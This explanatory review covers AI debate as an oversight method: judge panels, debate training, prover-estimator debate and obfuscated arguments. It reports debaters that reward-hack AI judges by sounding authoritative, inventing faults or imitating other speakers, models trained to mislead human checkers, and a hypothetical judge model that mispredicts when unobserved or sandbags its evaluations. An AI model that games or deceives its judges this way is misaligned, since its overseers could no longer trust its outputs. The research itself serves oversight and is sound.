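This is surprising, because discussion has helped people a great deal on other tasks. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom*, describe an experiment with 5,180 people at a public event in Buenos Aires. Everyone wrote down answers to eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five, and each group tried to agree on answers to four of the eight questions, with one minute for each. Finally, everyone answered all eight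 again alone.

The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. After the discussion, people's own answers had 31% less error. The crowd's average improved by less than 3% on questions the groups had not discussed, so the gains did not come from having a second try. Navajas and colleagues also simulated seven simple rules that groups might have followed, such as taking the median or going with the most confident member, and the real groups did better than all of them. In a follow-up with 100 students, participants said they had mainly shared arguments and reasoned together.

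Their discussions probably brought out knowledge that not everyone had. For example, one person might know the height of a familiar building, and another might remember how the tower looks beside it. Carro and colleagues' judges were non-experts who had all read the same debate, in which two capable models had already made the main arguments for each side. The judges may have had little to add except which side they found convincing, which would explain why talking made them surer but no more accurate.

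Whether discussion helps also depends on the type of question. A group estimating a height can discard a wild guess or settle on a number between its members' answers. Judges choosing between two statements cannot compromise, so discussion helps only if it moves more of them towards the truth than away from it.

Navajas and colleagues also cite Bahrami and colleagues (2010) as evidence that people who talk face to face can convey how sure they are and give the more reliable member more influence. This works only if the members differ in reliability and know it. Among people who all know little about exascale computing, the most confident person may be no more reliable than the others.

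The two experiments agree more closely than their headline results suggest. In Buenos Aires, a single group's answer was no better than the average of its five members' first answers. The large gains came from combining the answers of several groups that had talked separately. Discussion made answers within a group more alike but increased the differences between groups, so the groups' errors could cancel out. Averaging the answers of one person from each of five groups worked better than averaging the first answers of the whole auditorium.

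Carro and colleagues looked at each person's answer after one discussion and did not combine verdicts from separate groups. A closer test of the same idea would have several small groups discuss a debate separately and then take a vote across the groups. The vote might still give the wrong answer if every group had read the same misleading transcript. In Buenos Aires, the questions were general knowledge, and nobody was trying to persuade participants of a false answer.

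### Panels of AI judges

A developer could assemble a panel of AI models much more cheaply than a panel of people, but debate did not reliably help even single AI judges in Carro and colleagues' study. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% (p = .044), while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may be chance (p = .068). These models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to learn from a debate than people did.

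Some of the smaller models also strongly favoured whichever argument came first. Llama 3.1 8B was right 83.3% of the time when the true side came first and 42.4% when it came second. A vote among seven copies of that model would strengthen the bias, because they would all share it. Showing each debate in both orders addresses this bias better than adding judges does.

The researchers instructed each model on a panel to hold either a true or a false belief about the topic. Judges with the true belief outnumbered the others by one on half of the panels and were outnumbered by one on the rest. "Same model" in the table means that every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4. The judges on the mixed panels came from five different models, and each also had a persona with attributes such as a religion and a political affiliation.

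| Method | Final accuracy, 3 judges | Final accuracy, 7 judges |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, same model | 53.8% | 56.3% |
| Confidence-weighted vote, same model | 55.3% | 62.1% |
| Discussion, same model | 50.0% | 48.1% |
| Discussion until all agree, same model | 44.0% | not tested |
| Discussion, mixed panel | 63.1% | 64.3% |

None of the differences between three and seven judges was statistically significant, but the design gave larger panels little chance to do better. A majority vote among three judges was right 95.5% of the time when most of them held the true belief and 12.1% of the time when most held the false one. With equal numbers of each kind of panel, the average has to be close to 50%, and moving from a two-to-one split to a four-to-three split doesn't change that. The result clearly shows that adding judges cannot correct a false belief that most of them share, but it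 doesn't show that extra judges are useless when their errors are independent.

Requiring the judges to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = .022). Part of this fall may come from the scoring, because the researchers counted the 4.1% of panels that failed to agree as wrong. Judges also conformed to the majority. When the panel had to agree, 53.8% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 5.1% of those in the majority. Without that requirement, the figures were 25.1% and 8.2%. A lone judge faced the same pressure whether their answer was right or wrong.

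Discussion clearly helped only the mixed panels of seven, whose accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = .006). In these panels, judges in the minority changed their answers more often when their belief was false (27.8%) than when it was true (11.1%). In the same-model panels, minority judges changed their answers more often when their belief was true. The mixed panels differed in both models and personas, so the experiment cannot show which of the two mattered. The researchers also did not test voting with mixed panels. In *SLMJury*, however, no group of AI judges that discussed right-or-wrong verdicts did better than its strongest member alone. The best group was right 87.0% of the time, while its strongest member was right 87.8% of the time.

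Weighting verdicts by confidence is also riskier with AI judges. Judges with an implanted false belief were more confident when they followed it than when they answered correctly, so a weighted vote would count their mistakes more heavily than their correct answers.

### How many verdicts should each debate get?

Suppose a developer can collect seven human verdicts. They could have seven people judge one debate, or have one person judge each of seven debates about similar claims. If each judge is right 60% of the time, independently, the honest debater has a 71% chance of winning the panel's majority vote and the same chance of winning most of the seven separate debates. For training, the second option therefore removes just as much random error, and the AI learns from seven debates instead of one. It takes more computing time, but human attention is likely to be scarcer.

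The seven verdicts should still come from different people, so that one judge's peculiar beliefs don't determine the reward every time. A developer who does use a panel in training could reward each debater according to its share of the votes. In the earlier example, where each judge was right only 20% of the time on some claims, lying about those claims would then earn an average of 0.6, the same as with a single judge, instead of 0.93 under majority voting. But telling the truth would also earn less than under majority voting on claims that most judges get right.

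Panels make more sense when a single verdict matters by itself, such as one that researchers will use to check the simulated judge, or one that decides whether to trust a particular safety claim. In the second case, the developer might accept the claim only if every judge does. If three independent judges each accept 20% of false claims and 80% of true ones, the developer would then accept only 0.8% of false claims, but would also reject about half of the true ones.

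Shared errors also weaken this protection. Kohli's nine models all gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, about 1 in 5,000 unanimous answers would have been wrong, but 9.1% were.

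## What happens when debaters are trained to win over the judge?

In almost all the experiments so far, researchers asked an existing model to argue a side and recorded whether the judge got the answer right, but didn't train the debaters on the verdicts. Debate training would reward debaters based on the judge's verdicts over many thousands of debates. A judge who copes well with untrained debaters may do badly against debaters trained this way.

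### How training amplifies an error

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question and the judge scores each one. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely, and the process repeats with the adjusted model. Whether an answer is true affects training only through the judge's scores.

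Suppose a judge accepts 10% of ordinary wrong answers but 90% of wrong answers that use a certain trick, and an untrained model uses the trick in 1% of its wrong answers. A researcher who tests the judge before training will find that it accepts 10.8% of wrong answers. If each round of training doubles the odds that the model uses the trick, then after ten rounds the trick will appear in 91% of wrong answers, and the judge will accept 83% of them. The judge had the same weakness at the start, but the trick was too rare to have much effect on the test.

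Right answers can compete with the trick only if the model is able to produce them. On a question beyond its ability, every answer it tries is wrong, so training can only favour the more convincing wrong answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, expresses this as a formula. Let a be the share of answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and m the share of right answers it rejects. The judge's approval rate then exceeds the model's true accuracy by

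(1 − a)f − am.

A model that gets a share a of questions right can inflate its approval by at most 1 − a, the share it gets wrong. The limit is therefore 10 percentage points for a model that is right 90% of the time and 80 for one that is right 20% of the time.

Tricks for pleasing a judge may also generalise better than problem-solving skills. When researchers at Google DeepMind trained models on a fifth of their usual mathematics problems, the models' ability to please an AI judge carried over to new problems better than their ability to solve them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* suggests this is because a judge has much the same weaknesses on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific to each problem.

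### The first training experiments

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training debaters to win could help the judge. Two copies of a small model, Llama 3 8B, argued about a short story that the judge could not see. The researchers rewarded each speech according to how confident an AI judge became in the speaker's side. Training raised the model's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶). Training consultants in the same way did not improve accuracy.

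The trained debater quoted almost twice as much of the story as before. The trained consultant mostly repeated itself, and 98% of the material it quoted in its second speech came from its first. Arnesen and colleagues showed the speeches to a second AI judge that had played no part in training. The two judges agreed closely on which versions of the debater were more persuasive (a correlation of 0.98), but much less on the consultants (0.51). Perhaps the consultants had partly learned what worked on one judge, while the debaters had learned skills that worked more generally.

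This was a short training run with a small model, and the judge's main handicap was that it could not read the story. The result does not show whether debate would still help after longer training, or when the judge could see everything but was less able than the debaters.

### One speaker, a critic and a rebuttal

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026) tested this with stronger models and harder problems, using competition-style mathematics. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. An AI judge supplied the training reward, and the researchers used an answer key only to measure the results.

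The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve 66.7% of the test problems by itself. The model in training was a version of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, which started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. The judge stayed frozen, so it could not learn from its mistakes. The researchers compared three arrangements:

- **One speaker:** Alice solves the problem, and the judge decides whether her final answer is right.
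- **Speaker and critic:** Bob, played by the same model, criticises Alice's solution before the judge decides.
- **Speaker, critic and rebuttal:** Alice also replies to Bob's criticism.

The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each solution. If six favoured Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

To track the judge, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 if the verdicts match the truth perfectly, around 0 if they are no better than chance, and −1 if they are always wrong:

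MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of right solutions the judge accepts, TN the wrong ones it rejects, FP the wrong ones it accepts, and FN the right ones it rejects. Suppose Alice submits 70 right solutions and 30 wrong ones. A judge that accepts 63 of the right ones and 6 of the wrong ones has an accuracy of 87% and an MCC of 0.69. If Alice learns to hide her mistakes, the judge might accept 68 of the right ones and 24 of the wrong ones. Accuracy would still be 74%, but the MCC would fall to 0.29.

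With one speaker, the judge's MCC fell steadily during training. Alice's reward kept rising, while the share of problems she solved peaked and then declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off near its peak.

Peak accuracy was only a little higher with a critic, at 74.7% against 72.6% without one. Rewarding Alice directly for right answers, roughly the best any judge could do, gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The researchers care more that accuracy didn't decline with a critic than about the two-point gain. This seems right, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

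Some of the stability may come from slower training. With two players, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and they used only half of each batch to train Alice to solve problems. Both changes would slow reward hacking even if Bob's criticism were useless. But when the researchers matched each player against earlier and later versions of the other, both seemed to have stopped improving by about 40% of the way through training. Accuracy held up after that point, which slower learning alone would not easily explain.

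Bob also had to keep learning. In preliminary experiments, critics that stayed frozen while Alice trained did no better than having no critic, and sometimes did worse. Showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better was not enough either, because Alice learned to exploit that judge faster than one who saw a single solution.

### What the debaters learned

Without a critic, Alice learned to sound authoritative, skip steps, dismiss some problems as faulty, and write as if another participant in the debate were speaking. By 30% of the way through training, she did the last of these in about 90% of her solutions. Meanwhile, the judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

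The critic suppressed most of these habits, though Alice still took shortcuts. Bob often pointed out steps that she really had skipped, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems. When he was instructed to confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge, he often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. He ended up behaving the same way as when he was instructed to make the strongest case against Alice, because the reward was the same.

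The reward could also override bad instructions. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she did so at first, then learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the usual accuracy. They acknowledge that this was a fairly mild test. A harmful aim acquired in training might be much harder to remove.

### A weaker judge and an extra reply

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. It could no longer solve most problems itself and had to rely on the debaters. With one speaker, training led to reward hacking much faster than before. Adding a critic slowed it, and adding a rebuttal from Alice slowed it further.

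With the rebuttal, Alice's accuracy was nearly as high as with the normal judge and a critic. The weakened judge's MCC started lower but fell at a similar rate. The rate may matter more than the starting level, since Alice can still learn something from a mediocre judge whose errors stay the same. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, the rebuttal had not helped, presumably because there was little decline left to prevent.

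The extra round did not make the debaters more honest. With the weakened judge, Bob often invented faults in Alice's work, and she responded with emphatic accusations. Yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it had seen both Bob's criticism and Alice's reply. This partly supports debate's central idea that a second reply can expose a bad criticism, although the replies were poor.

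### Does it matter if the critic fools the judge?

After training, the developer keeps only Alice's first answer from the debate. Google DeepMind's account of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* therefore compares Bob to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible, whatever the truth. On this view, it is acceptable for Bob to mislead the judge as long as Alice learns to answer correctly.

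This can work up to a point. What Alice learns depends on how differently the judge treats her right and wrong answers. If Bob persuades the judge to reject 70% of her right answers and 90% of her wrong ones, the judge is wrong about most of her right answers, but she still wins more often by being right. If he persuades the judge to reject nearly everything, being right gains her almost nothing.

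In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's criticisms grew long, he won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Limiting him to between 50 and 150 words prevented this, though the limit could also stop him from explaining a subtle mistake. The researchers think that debaters will probably hack the judge unless the developer restricts them.

In a similar experiment in 2026, described in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Wells and colleagues found both effects together. Their solver became more accurate at mathematics while their critic learned to exploit a weaker AI judge with spurious objections. Better answers therefore don't prove that the judge is rejecting spurious objections. The two teams may have reached different results on judge hacking because Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could already solve, or because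 the teams used different models.

Critics trained to help the judge can also struggle. In another Google DeepMind experiment, the researchers kept Alice fixed and used the answer key to train Bob. Bob learned fairly well to say whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict. The judge may have been too erratic for Bob to learn from, or may have changed its verdict too rarely. Either way, debate training needs a judge whose verdict changes in response to good arguments but not bad ones.

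### Do the same errors fool other judges?

If each judge had its own weaknesses, a developer could catch a hacked judge by asking another one. Zhou tested this with models trained on their own verdicts about their own answers, without an opponent. The main experiment used grade-school mathematics and a small model, Qwen3-4B, which had to answer without reasoning first. Training raised the share of its own answers that the model approved from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

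Zhou then showed the answers to models from other companies. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted in one run. The strict panel accepted an answer only if the Qwen, Llama and Gemma models in the first three rows all accepted it.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model in training) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
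| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Strict panel of three | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Over three runs, the panel accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers after training, more than it did in this run. Much of this error was present before training, but training the debaters against a single judge increased it. Rewarding the debaters for winning the panel's approval did not fix this. The panel then accepted 73% of wrong answers, up from 41%, and Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, accepted 85%, up from 56%.

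Zhou's explanation is that all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, so an answer that looks plausible to one often looks plausible to the others. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models repeated another judge model's wrong verdicts on health questions 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected by chance, even though nobody had trained a model to fool them.

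When the judge had to commit to its own answer before assessing the proposed one, it accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when it was simply told to recompute the answer. But this judge could solve 93% of the problems when it tried. In a programming test, committing first made the smallest judge slightly easier to exploit, because its own solutions were mostly wrong.

Debate is meant for questions the judge can't answer alone, so this remedy won't work at the top level. It might work for the leaf claims of a recursive debate, which the judge is supposed to be able to decide directly. Zhou also notes that debate has a defence these experiments lacked, an opponent who can point out the error.

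### What this means for human judges

The results above show that training can expose weaknesses in a judge that were rare or invisible at the start, and that an opponent can delay or reduce the damage. But all of these results come from AI judges, so they don't show which tricks would work on people, how quickly debaters would find them, or whether a critic would protect a person as well as it protected Gemini.

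People may be harder or easier to win over than an AI judge. A solution written in the judge's voice would probably not fool many people. People can also become suspicious of a trick they have seen many times, which a frozen model cannot do, but this advantage would disappear if a developer gave each person only a few debates. The Google DeepMind judge resembled the debaters in design and training, so a person facing a far more capable AI might fail in different ways. Carro and colleagues found that even untrained debaters affect people and AI judges differently.

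The best-known attempt to measure the effect on people is disputed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to score well with automatic stand-ins for human approval, again with no opponent, and then asked people to check the answers. On programming problems, people accepted 47.9% of wrong answers after the training, up from 29.6%, although they spent slightly longer checking.

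However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found major bugs in the training set-up that made it unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. Training could still plausibly teach models to mislead people, but it would be unwise to rely on these figures for the size of the effect.

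### Building a simulated judge

The results are more relevant to the simulated judge, which would be an AI model trained to predict human verdicts. If 70 out of 100 people would side with Alice in a debate, the ideal prediction is 70%.

Arnesen and colleagues built a similar judge for their 2024 experiment. The original GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident and agreed with consultants 72% of the time, even though they argued for the right answer in only half the cases. The researchers trained it further on human verdicts from the New York University and Khan experiments, which made it more accurate and better calibrated on new transcripts. However, they wanted it to judge well, so it may not judge the way a person would.

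A faithful imitation of human judges copies their mistakes, so debaters can find those mistakes by trying far more arguments on it than any group of people could read. An unfaithful imitation may not copy them. *Judge AI* reports that a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant influenced 31 US federal judges in a simulated appeal but did not influence GPT-4o. A developer who tested appeals to sympathy on GPT-4o would have wrongly concluded that they don't work on judges.

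The model can also add errors, especially on arguments unlike any in its training data. Debate training makes such arguments more common because it keeps changing how the debaters argue, so a developer would need to collect human verdicts on recent debates and update the model during training.

Ordinary measures of agreement can miss the problem. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the simulated judge approved any program that passed the two simplest tests. Its verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person and another. Yet a program could get full approval while failing every harder test. A better check would compare the simulated judge with people on debates from late in training, and look separately at the kinds of argument that had become more common.

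The two error limits in Buhl and colleagues' safety case add up if both hold. For example, if people are wrong on at most 2% of claims and the simulated judge differs from their answers on at most 3%, the judge can be wrong on at most 5%. But the claims that debaters bring to the judge change during training, so the developer would have to keep checking both limits.

### A judge that misleads on purpose

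Collecting more human verdicts can correct a model that mispredicts human judgement by mistake, but it may not reveal one that misrepresents human judgement deliberately. Such a model could predict accurately whenever it expected its predictions to be checked, and otherwise favour the system being trained.

Buhl and colleagues propose testing how good the judge model is at deception and instrumental reasoning (working out what steps would serve a goal). A model that does badly at both probably couldn't keep up a hidden policy of misjudging debates. This argument assumes the model isn't deliberately failing the tests.

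If a judge is too capable for this argument, Buhl and colleagues hope to use the same protections as for the debaters. The main one is an "exploration guarantee", evidence that a model is not avoiding behaviour that would earn it much more reward. If a judge model is rewarded for matching human verdicts, each deliberate misprediction lowers its reward, so such a guarantee would be evidence against sabotage. This would hold only for debates that people have judged, and nobody yet knows how to obtain a reliable guarantee.

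The developer also faces a tradeoff in choosing a judge. It is easier to show that a weak model is incapable of deception, but debaters can exploit a weak model sooner, as they did with Google DeepMind's weakened judge. The extra rebuttal partly made up for that weakness, so the developer has some room to choose a less capable judge.

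## Which debate rules reduce judge error without barring any claim?

Besides adding a rebuttal, developers can change many rules without barring any claim. They can set how much each side writes and who speaks first, let one debater question the other, or change how a debate moves from a claim to its parts. Most of these rules protect the judge from something a debater does, such as padding an argument or changing the meaning of a word halfway through. They help much less when the judge understands a claim but is wrong about it.

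### Length, order and timing

An equal word limit stops a debater from winning by writing more than its opponent, a trick that Liu and colleagues tested. Carro and colleagues allowed 100 words per turn to hold their judges' attention. But judges need enough text to follow an argument. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues, nine found longer arguments easier to judge and six saw no difference. A fairly generous equal limit therefore seems better than a very short one.

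The effect of speaking order is less clear. Liu and colleagues' judges did better when the truthful side spoke first, but the stories in those debates may have been easier. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), which used subjective questions, found that taking turns favours the second debater. *When Order Matters* (2026) found an advantage for the first speaker, but in a set-up where several AI models answered in turn and the majority's answer counted. Groups of one strong and two weak models were more accurate on average when the strong model spoke first than when it spoke last. The direction of the effect seems to vary, so a developer can't simply correct for a known bias.

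The easiest remedy is to randomise the speaking order. Suppose a judge picks the truthful side 65% of the time when it speaks first and 45% when it speaks second. If the truthful side always spoke second, a debater would do better by lying. With a random order, the truthful side wins 55% of the time, so if a win scores 1 and a loss −1, honesty scores an average of 0.1 per debate. The judge is still as biased, but the bias no longer always favours the same side.

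Khan and colleagues recommended showing the judge every debate twice with the order swapped, which doubles the judging. When Kenton and colleagues tried this with AI judges, average accuracy did not change significantly, and they concluded that a random order is enough. Using both orders still makes sense for a single important verdict, because the error can't average out over other debates.

Simultaneous turns also prevent either debater from gaining an advantage by seeing the opponent's latest argument before replying. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write each turn at the same time, with only the earlier rounds visible. The judge still has to read one argument before the other, so the researchers also produced a version of every debate with the order swapped.

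Letting both sides open at once also makes it harder for either to control how the judge thinks about the question. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments at OpenAI in 2019 with human debaters. The dishonest debater often broke the problem down in a misleading way, and could then make claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. An honest debater who only attacked these claims tended to do badly, so the researchers had both debaters present their own case and attack the other's.

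Recursive debate can't be fully symmetric in this way, because Bob can't criticise Alice's argument before she has made it. These rules also don't prevent some tricks of presentation. A debater limited to 100 words can still fill them with jargon or keep returning to the facts it stated first.

### Questioning a saved copy of the opponent

Barnes and colleagues wanted a debate format that would let judges find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They used short but tricky physics questions that their debaters understood well and their judges found confusing. At first the debaters wrote freely, and even very capable judges who spent about an hour on a debate were unreliable. A dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or respond with another question.

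The researchers then switched to a recursive format. Each debater supported a position with two to four short claims, the other side raised objections, and the next round focused on one disputed objection. The format made it harder to change the subject, but debaters had only 250 characters per argument, too few to define an unfamiliar idea precisely. Dishonest debaters began to win by using a term in two senses.

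One question concerned an iceberg with a large air bubble in it, floating in a tub of water. Suppose Alice makes this false argument:

1. When the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water.
2. Therefore, the water in the tub spills over.

If "the iceberg" means only the ice, step 1 is true, because more of the ice is now under water. But step 2 doesn't follow, because the air no longer takes up space below the surface. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, step 2 would follow, but step 1 is false. Alice says she meant only the ice when Bob attacks step 1, and both when he attacks step 2. Barnes and colleagues found that explaining such a switch to the judge didn't reliably work, even with a fairly simple idea such as displacement. The judge can't just penalise vague wording, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters will also be vague.

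Their remedy is cross-examination of a saved copy. Bob puts a question to a copy of Alice from the moment just after she made her argument. The copy hasn't seen his objection, so it doesn't know which answer would help her. Bob might ask whether "the iceberg" includes the air:

- If the copy says it means only the ice, Bob attacks step 2.
- If the copy says it includes the air, Bob attacks step 1.
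- If he asks several times and gets different answers, he shows the judge the contradiction.
- If the copy avoids the question, he can rephrase it and then show the judge the evasive replies.

Bob can ask roughly ten times outside the debate and choose which exchange to present, so the judge reads only that one.

In theory, cross-examination also lets debate settle harder problems. The judge may be unable to read a full description of an intermediate stage of a long calculation, so Alice can change the details later. With saved copies, she has to fix those details at the start. Barnes and colleagues say this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are far too long for the judge to read.

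There is little practical evidence. Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination seemed to help, but gave no figures for judges' accuracy. They also couldn't copy their human debaters, so if one gave an unexpected answer, both debaters went back to the earlier round, fixed the answer and replayed the debate from there. This relied on both acting in good faith. Copying a debater is much easier with AI models, since a developer can rerun the model on the transcript up to the relevant point.

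A dishonest Alice benefits if Bob can't predict her answers, but she also needs her own copies to answer alike. If Bob is another copy of the same model, whatever lets Alice's copies coordinate may also let him predict their answers. The researchers thought the game might have no equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change), so training could be unstable.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

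Cross-examination helps an honest debater who knows where the flaw in an opponent's argument is. During the 2019 experiments, Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes. She was confident one argument was wrong, because its conclusion would allow a perpetual motion machine if there were no friction, but she couldn't find the mistake. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, and a dishonest debater can create it on purpose.

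*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses an example about prime numbers to explain the problem. Take a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors may be practically impossible. Alice nevertheless claims that it is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that each contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, but Bob doesn't know which, so he has to guess. Alice then divides the range he chose into ten smaller ones.

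After six rounds, Bob has only a one-in-a-million chance of having chosen the false statement every time, so he will almost certainly end up at a range that contains no factor. The judge can correctly accept Alice's statement about that range, and Alice will still win with a false claim. Better judges wouldn't help, because the mistake is treating Bob's failure to find a flaw as evidence that there isn't one.

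One solution is for Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob points to a bad step, and the judge checks only that step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the number of human judgements then stays constant however long the argument is, and that the honest side needs little more computation than the task itself. But an AI may reach its answer through a short series of steps that people can't follow, and the version that people can follow may be far too long to write.

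### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the recursive structure but give Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, still divides a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the false one and only says how likely each is to be true. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. When they reach a leaf claim, a person judges it and Alice receives

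s × (v − p),

where p is Bob's probability, v is 1 if the person accepts the claim and 0 if not, and s is +1 if Alice said that p was too low and −1 if she said it was too high. Bob receives the opposite amount. Earlier rounds have similar rewards, which depend on whether Bob's probabilities for the subclaims fit the probability he gave for the claim above them.

In the example of the large number, Bob can give each of the ten statements a probability of 90%. If Alice says this is too low for one of them, and she knows no more than he does, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero. Bob can also win without finding the flaw by saying that the original claim is false, because he knows that one of the ten statements must be false.

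However, a dishonest Bob could use the same probabilities against a true claim. If the number is prime, all ten statements are true, but Bob can still insist that exactly one is false and give each a probability of 90%. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only ten percentage points on each statement, so Alice gains very little by challenging him. The rules provide no way to distinguish this case from the previous one.

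Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need the argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities only slightly affect the conclusion. More precisely, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. The ten-range argument has a ρ of 10, because one mistake anywhere overturns it.

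An argument can be less sensitive to individual errors when its evidence accumulates. In an example adapted from the paper, 20 of 30 studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that most studies support it. The majority disappears only if at least five of the 20 are wrong. If each study has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4%, even if the errors tend to occur together. This bound is four times the bound for a single study, so ρ is 4, although there are 30 studies.

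If her argument is stable, an honest Alice who can answer all her own subclaims can win whatever Bob does. Against a dishonest Alice, Bob can win on average with computation comparable to hers, even if her argument is unstable. "Comparable" here allows a large multiple, because the bound on Bob's computation grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and over a billion for ten, so Alice has to divide her claims into only a few parts at a time. A July 2026 revision corrected the original theorem, whose definition of stability didn't support the proof.

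The rules don't bar any claim, but they make some true ones impossible to defend. If the only argument Alice can find needs every one of many steps to be right, Bob can defeat it by giving slightly low probabilities throughout. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol then rejects a true claim instead of accepting a false one. They suggest sending mathematical subclaims to a proof checker and reserving this kind of debate for less exact evidence.

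The result also applies once training has settled and Bob responds well to whatever Alice does. To approach this, the researchers recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. In the Google DeepMind experiments, critics that stopped learning while Alice trained did not help, which is consistent with this advice.

### Can stability absorb human mistakes?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say it is natural to require stability when people's judgements are fuzzy, since nobody should trust a conclusion that depends on many imprecise answers being exactly right. Their definition also gives a rough idea of how much human error an argument can tolerate, which is far less for a deep argument than for a shallow one. Suppose people have a 1% chance of misjudging each leaf claim, and every claim above the leaves has a ρ of 4. The chance of error is then at most 4% one level up, 16% two levels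 up and 64% three levels up. These are worst cases, and the chance of error would often be much lower if the mistakes were independent.

Stability limits the damage only when each answer in the argument is very likely to be right, so it doesn't protect against large systematic errors. If almost everyone overlooks a flaw in the design of drug trials, and five of the 20 favourable studies have it, the chance of a wrong answer about each of those five is close to 100%. Multiplying that by 4 gives no useful limit. People will accept all five studies and conclude that most of the evidence supports the drug when it doesn't.

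The theorem avoids this difficulty by treating human judgement at the leaves as the truth, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human error to future work. Irving notes in an online comment that systematic bias can make the full human-judged procedure unsafe, however well debate imitates it. Buhl and colleagues list a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input as separate requirements. Prover-estimator debate could meet the first without helping to meet the second.

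### How much does a judge have to read?

If a judge must read most of a long debate, lapses of attention are hard to avoid. *Debate is efficient with your time* introduces a measure of the minimum reading, called Debate Query Complexity (DQC). For a yes-or-no problem, it is the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the question and the transcript together, to reach the right verdict whichever debater is lying. A bit is a single 0 or 1. The main theorem is

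PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)},

where f is the problem and n is the length of the question in bits. PSPACE/poly is roughly the class of problems that debate can settle efficiently. The formula contains the logarithmic limit on a judge's look-ups and adds the converse, that debate can efficiently settle any problem that needs so little reading.

Alice writes down the result of every step in a calculation. Bob either accepts her answer or names one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob named, the result of that step, and the two values that went into it. For a calculation of s steps, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. If there are 1,048,576 steps, the judge reads 20 bits to find the disputed step and three to check it.

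No other set of rules could do much better. If a judge reads 19 bits, choosing each based on the bits already read, the possible sequences of choices cover at most about half a million different bits. If every bit of a million-bit question matters, the judge could never read some of the bits that matter. Letting the judge choose bits at random, and be wrong up to a third of the time, lowers the minimum number of bits the judge must read by no more than three.

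According to the paper, a question of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. This is somewhat optimistic, because the logarithm can have a multiplier. If the procedure for deciding the debate takes n² steps instead of n, the formula still gives only 43 bits for the same question.

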